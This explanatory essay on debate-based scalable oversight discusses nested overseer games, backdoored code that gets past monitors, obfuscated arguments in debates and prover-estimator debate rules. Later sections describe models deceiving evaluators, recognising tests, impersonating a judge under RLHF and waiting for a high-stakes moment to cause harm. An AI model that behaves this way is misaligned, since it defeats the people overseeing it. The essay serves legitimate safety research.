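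These percentages already include the benefit of bootstrapping. For each game, Engels and colleagues divided the 400 points into whatever number of steps gave the best chance of success, and required the overseer to win at every step. Whether smaller steps help depends on which side the game favours. Suppose every model's rating in both roles equals its general rating. In one step of 400 points, the overseer wins 9% of the time. In two steps of 200, it wins each step 24% of the time and both steps 6% of the time. Now suppose the rules give overseers a 400-point advantage. One step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%. The overseer is more likely to win each smaller step, but beyond a certain number of steps the extra chances to fail outweigh this.

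Backdoor Code is the most worrying of the four because opponents gain more from intelligence than overseers do. Two steps work best at moderate gaps, and a single step works best at large ones. However, more capable opponents did better mainly because their altered programs more often worked as intended. Once a backdoor worked, a more capable opponent was no more likely to get it past the overseer.

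The percentages are rough. The researchers played only single steps and multiplied to get the results for longer chains. They also assumed that the trends they measured would continue for stronger models, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect style. Winning every step also doesn't necessarily mean that every model in the chain is aligned. An overseer that finds a backdoor has caught one bad program, but the model that wrote it is no more trustworthy than before and may not be fit to oversee the next generation.

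### Flaws that neither debater can find

Some failures may not show up on small tasks. Debate is supposed to lead from a difficult question to a claim that the judge can check. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman hopes that every answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something a human fully understood. In the example where Alice counts the primes below a million, Bob can always tell which half of the range she has miscounted, but Barnes and Christiano found that a real opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

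An obfuscated argument has very many steps, only a few of which are false, and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it is, and splits the claim into two statements, that no prime factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. At least one of these is false, but the honest debater cannot say which without knowing where a factor lies. Each further split creates the same problem. The debate eventually reaches a small range of numbers that almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater appears to be right.

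They don't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more concerned about debates on physics problems, such as how icebergs float or how a ball on a string moves. For every question they studied, it seemed possible to construct an obfuscated argument that the judge could not distinguish from an honest one. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater never works out which claims are false, so an opponent has no hidden knowledge to expose.

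Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so rejecting every long argument would not solve the problem. Two honest argument trees from the physics debates had about 30 parts each, even with less than half of each tree written out. The largest disagreement over a final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which is probably too much to ask of a person.

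This problem can easily go unnoticed in a short debate. A judge can check every step of a ten-step argument, but if an argument has 10,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. Khan and colleagues limited debates to 900 words, and other experiments used similarly short exchanges or problems with a decisive counterexample. Commenting on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving wrote that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Their absence from those experiments is so far only weak evidence that they would be rare in debates about, say, a large research plan.

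### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice chooses one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
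4. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

Alice earns points, and Bob loses the same number, when Bob's estimates change from one round to the next, or differ from the human's verdict, in the direction she predicted.

Suppose Alice makes five claims, exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to pick the false claim and would usually fail. Under the newer rules, he can give each claim a 20% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose one of the true claims, so Bob's estimate is off by only 20 percentage points. When she divides that claim into five parts, he can give each part a 4% chance of being false, so she can't benefit from the error without knowing where it is.

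Bob could abuse this freedom by doubting sound arguments. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that do not depend too precisely on any small part of the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and define it with a number ρ. If each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ · ε.

One of their examples is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A 2% chance of error in each study would give at most an 8% chance that the majority is wrong. By contrast, a 1,000-step proof that fails if any step is false has a ρ of 1,000, so even a 0.1% chance of error per step would leave no useful guarantee.

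ρ also affects the cost of training. If Alice makes four claims per round for five rounds and Bob picks where to look at random, he will come across a single flaw about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 debates. With the new rules, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ⁵ instead, and 2⁵ is only 32.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest Alice can win against any Bob if her argument is stable and she knows the correct answer to every claim in it. Second, for any dishonest Alice, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average reward low, even when her argument is unstable. A correct but unstable argument may lose, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting good answers. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an earlier version's definition of stability.

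The results depend on further conditions:

- Alice must make only a few claims per round, since the computing power that the proof allows Bob grows more than eightfold with each additional claim.
- The two debaters must be the same model or similar ones. Irving explains in the comments that a much stronger Alice could use arguments Bob can't defend against.
- The human's verdicts must be free of systematic bias. Irving calls this a big issue, particularly because people tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which many organisations plan to evaluate with scalable oversight.
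- Training must actually find a good Bob. The proof shows that one exists, but its method of constructing him requires the correct answers.

Barnes admires the mathematics but does not think the protocol solves the examples in her original post. She had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but the protocol rejects both whenever they are fragile. She also doubts that there is a short, stable argument for everything a model has learned. One counterexample, which she credits to Christiano, is a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples. It may have learned what a sentence means from patterns in a huge amount of text, with no small set of independent reasons that would justify the translation.

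Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the new protocol for empirical ones, where many independent observations may support the same conclusion. But nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and proof alone can't settle this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work on the same stability condition. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), also theoretical, lists as an open problem whether debates between actual language models behave as its theory predicts.

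### Assigned lies and real motives

Even an experiment with a large capability gap would be incomplete if the model were dishonest only because it was told to be. In most debate experiments, researchers tell a model to defend a false answer. Engels and colleagues told models to hide backdoors or try to escape, and acknowledge that role-playing an escape differs greatly from attempting one. They would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially, but couldn't do this with many of the commercial models they tested. Training may also override such instructions, as it did in the DeepMind debate experiment when a model was told to give wrong answers.

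A model with an aim of its own could choose when to deceive. An assigned liar defends the wrong answer on about half of the questions, so judges see many lies. If a model lied only once in 10,000 cases, an experiment with 500 questions would have a 95% chance of containing no lie. Two models with their own aims might also cooperate against the judge, whereas assigned debaters usually oppose each other as instructed.

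A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This doesn't show that the models would behave differently as a result. But a question with two options, an assigned answer and a word limit looks very little like ordinary work, so a model that wanted to hide its intentions would have an easy cue that it was being tested.

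Researchers can still learn a good deal without giving a model hidden aims, because training alone can produce deception. Michael points out that RLHF can reward a model for misleading its evaluators. The models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to defend wrong answers convincingly, and the DeepMind model learned to impersonate its judge, without being told to, because approval earned reward. Such experiments test whether an oversight method rewards honesty more than deception, which matters whatever a model's aims are.

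The UK AI Security Institute goes further in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, arguing that the right rewards could also correct a model's aims in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does serious harm. Developers would keep training the model while it was in use to correct repeated bad behaviour. This would require good human judgements, a solution to obfuscated arguments and some assurance that the model tries out better behaviour during training, since training can't reward what a model never does. When stakes are high, a model could wait for one important opportunity and do serious harm before training corrects it.
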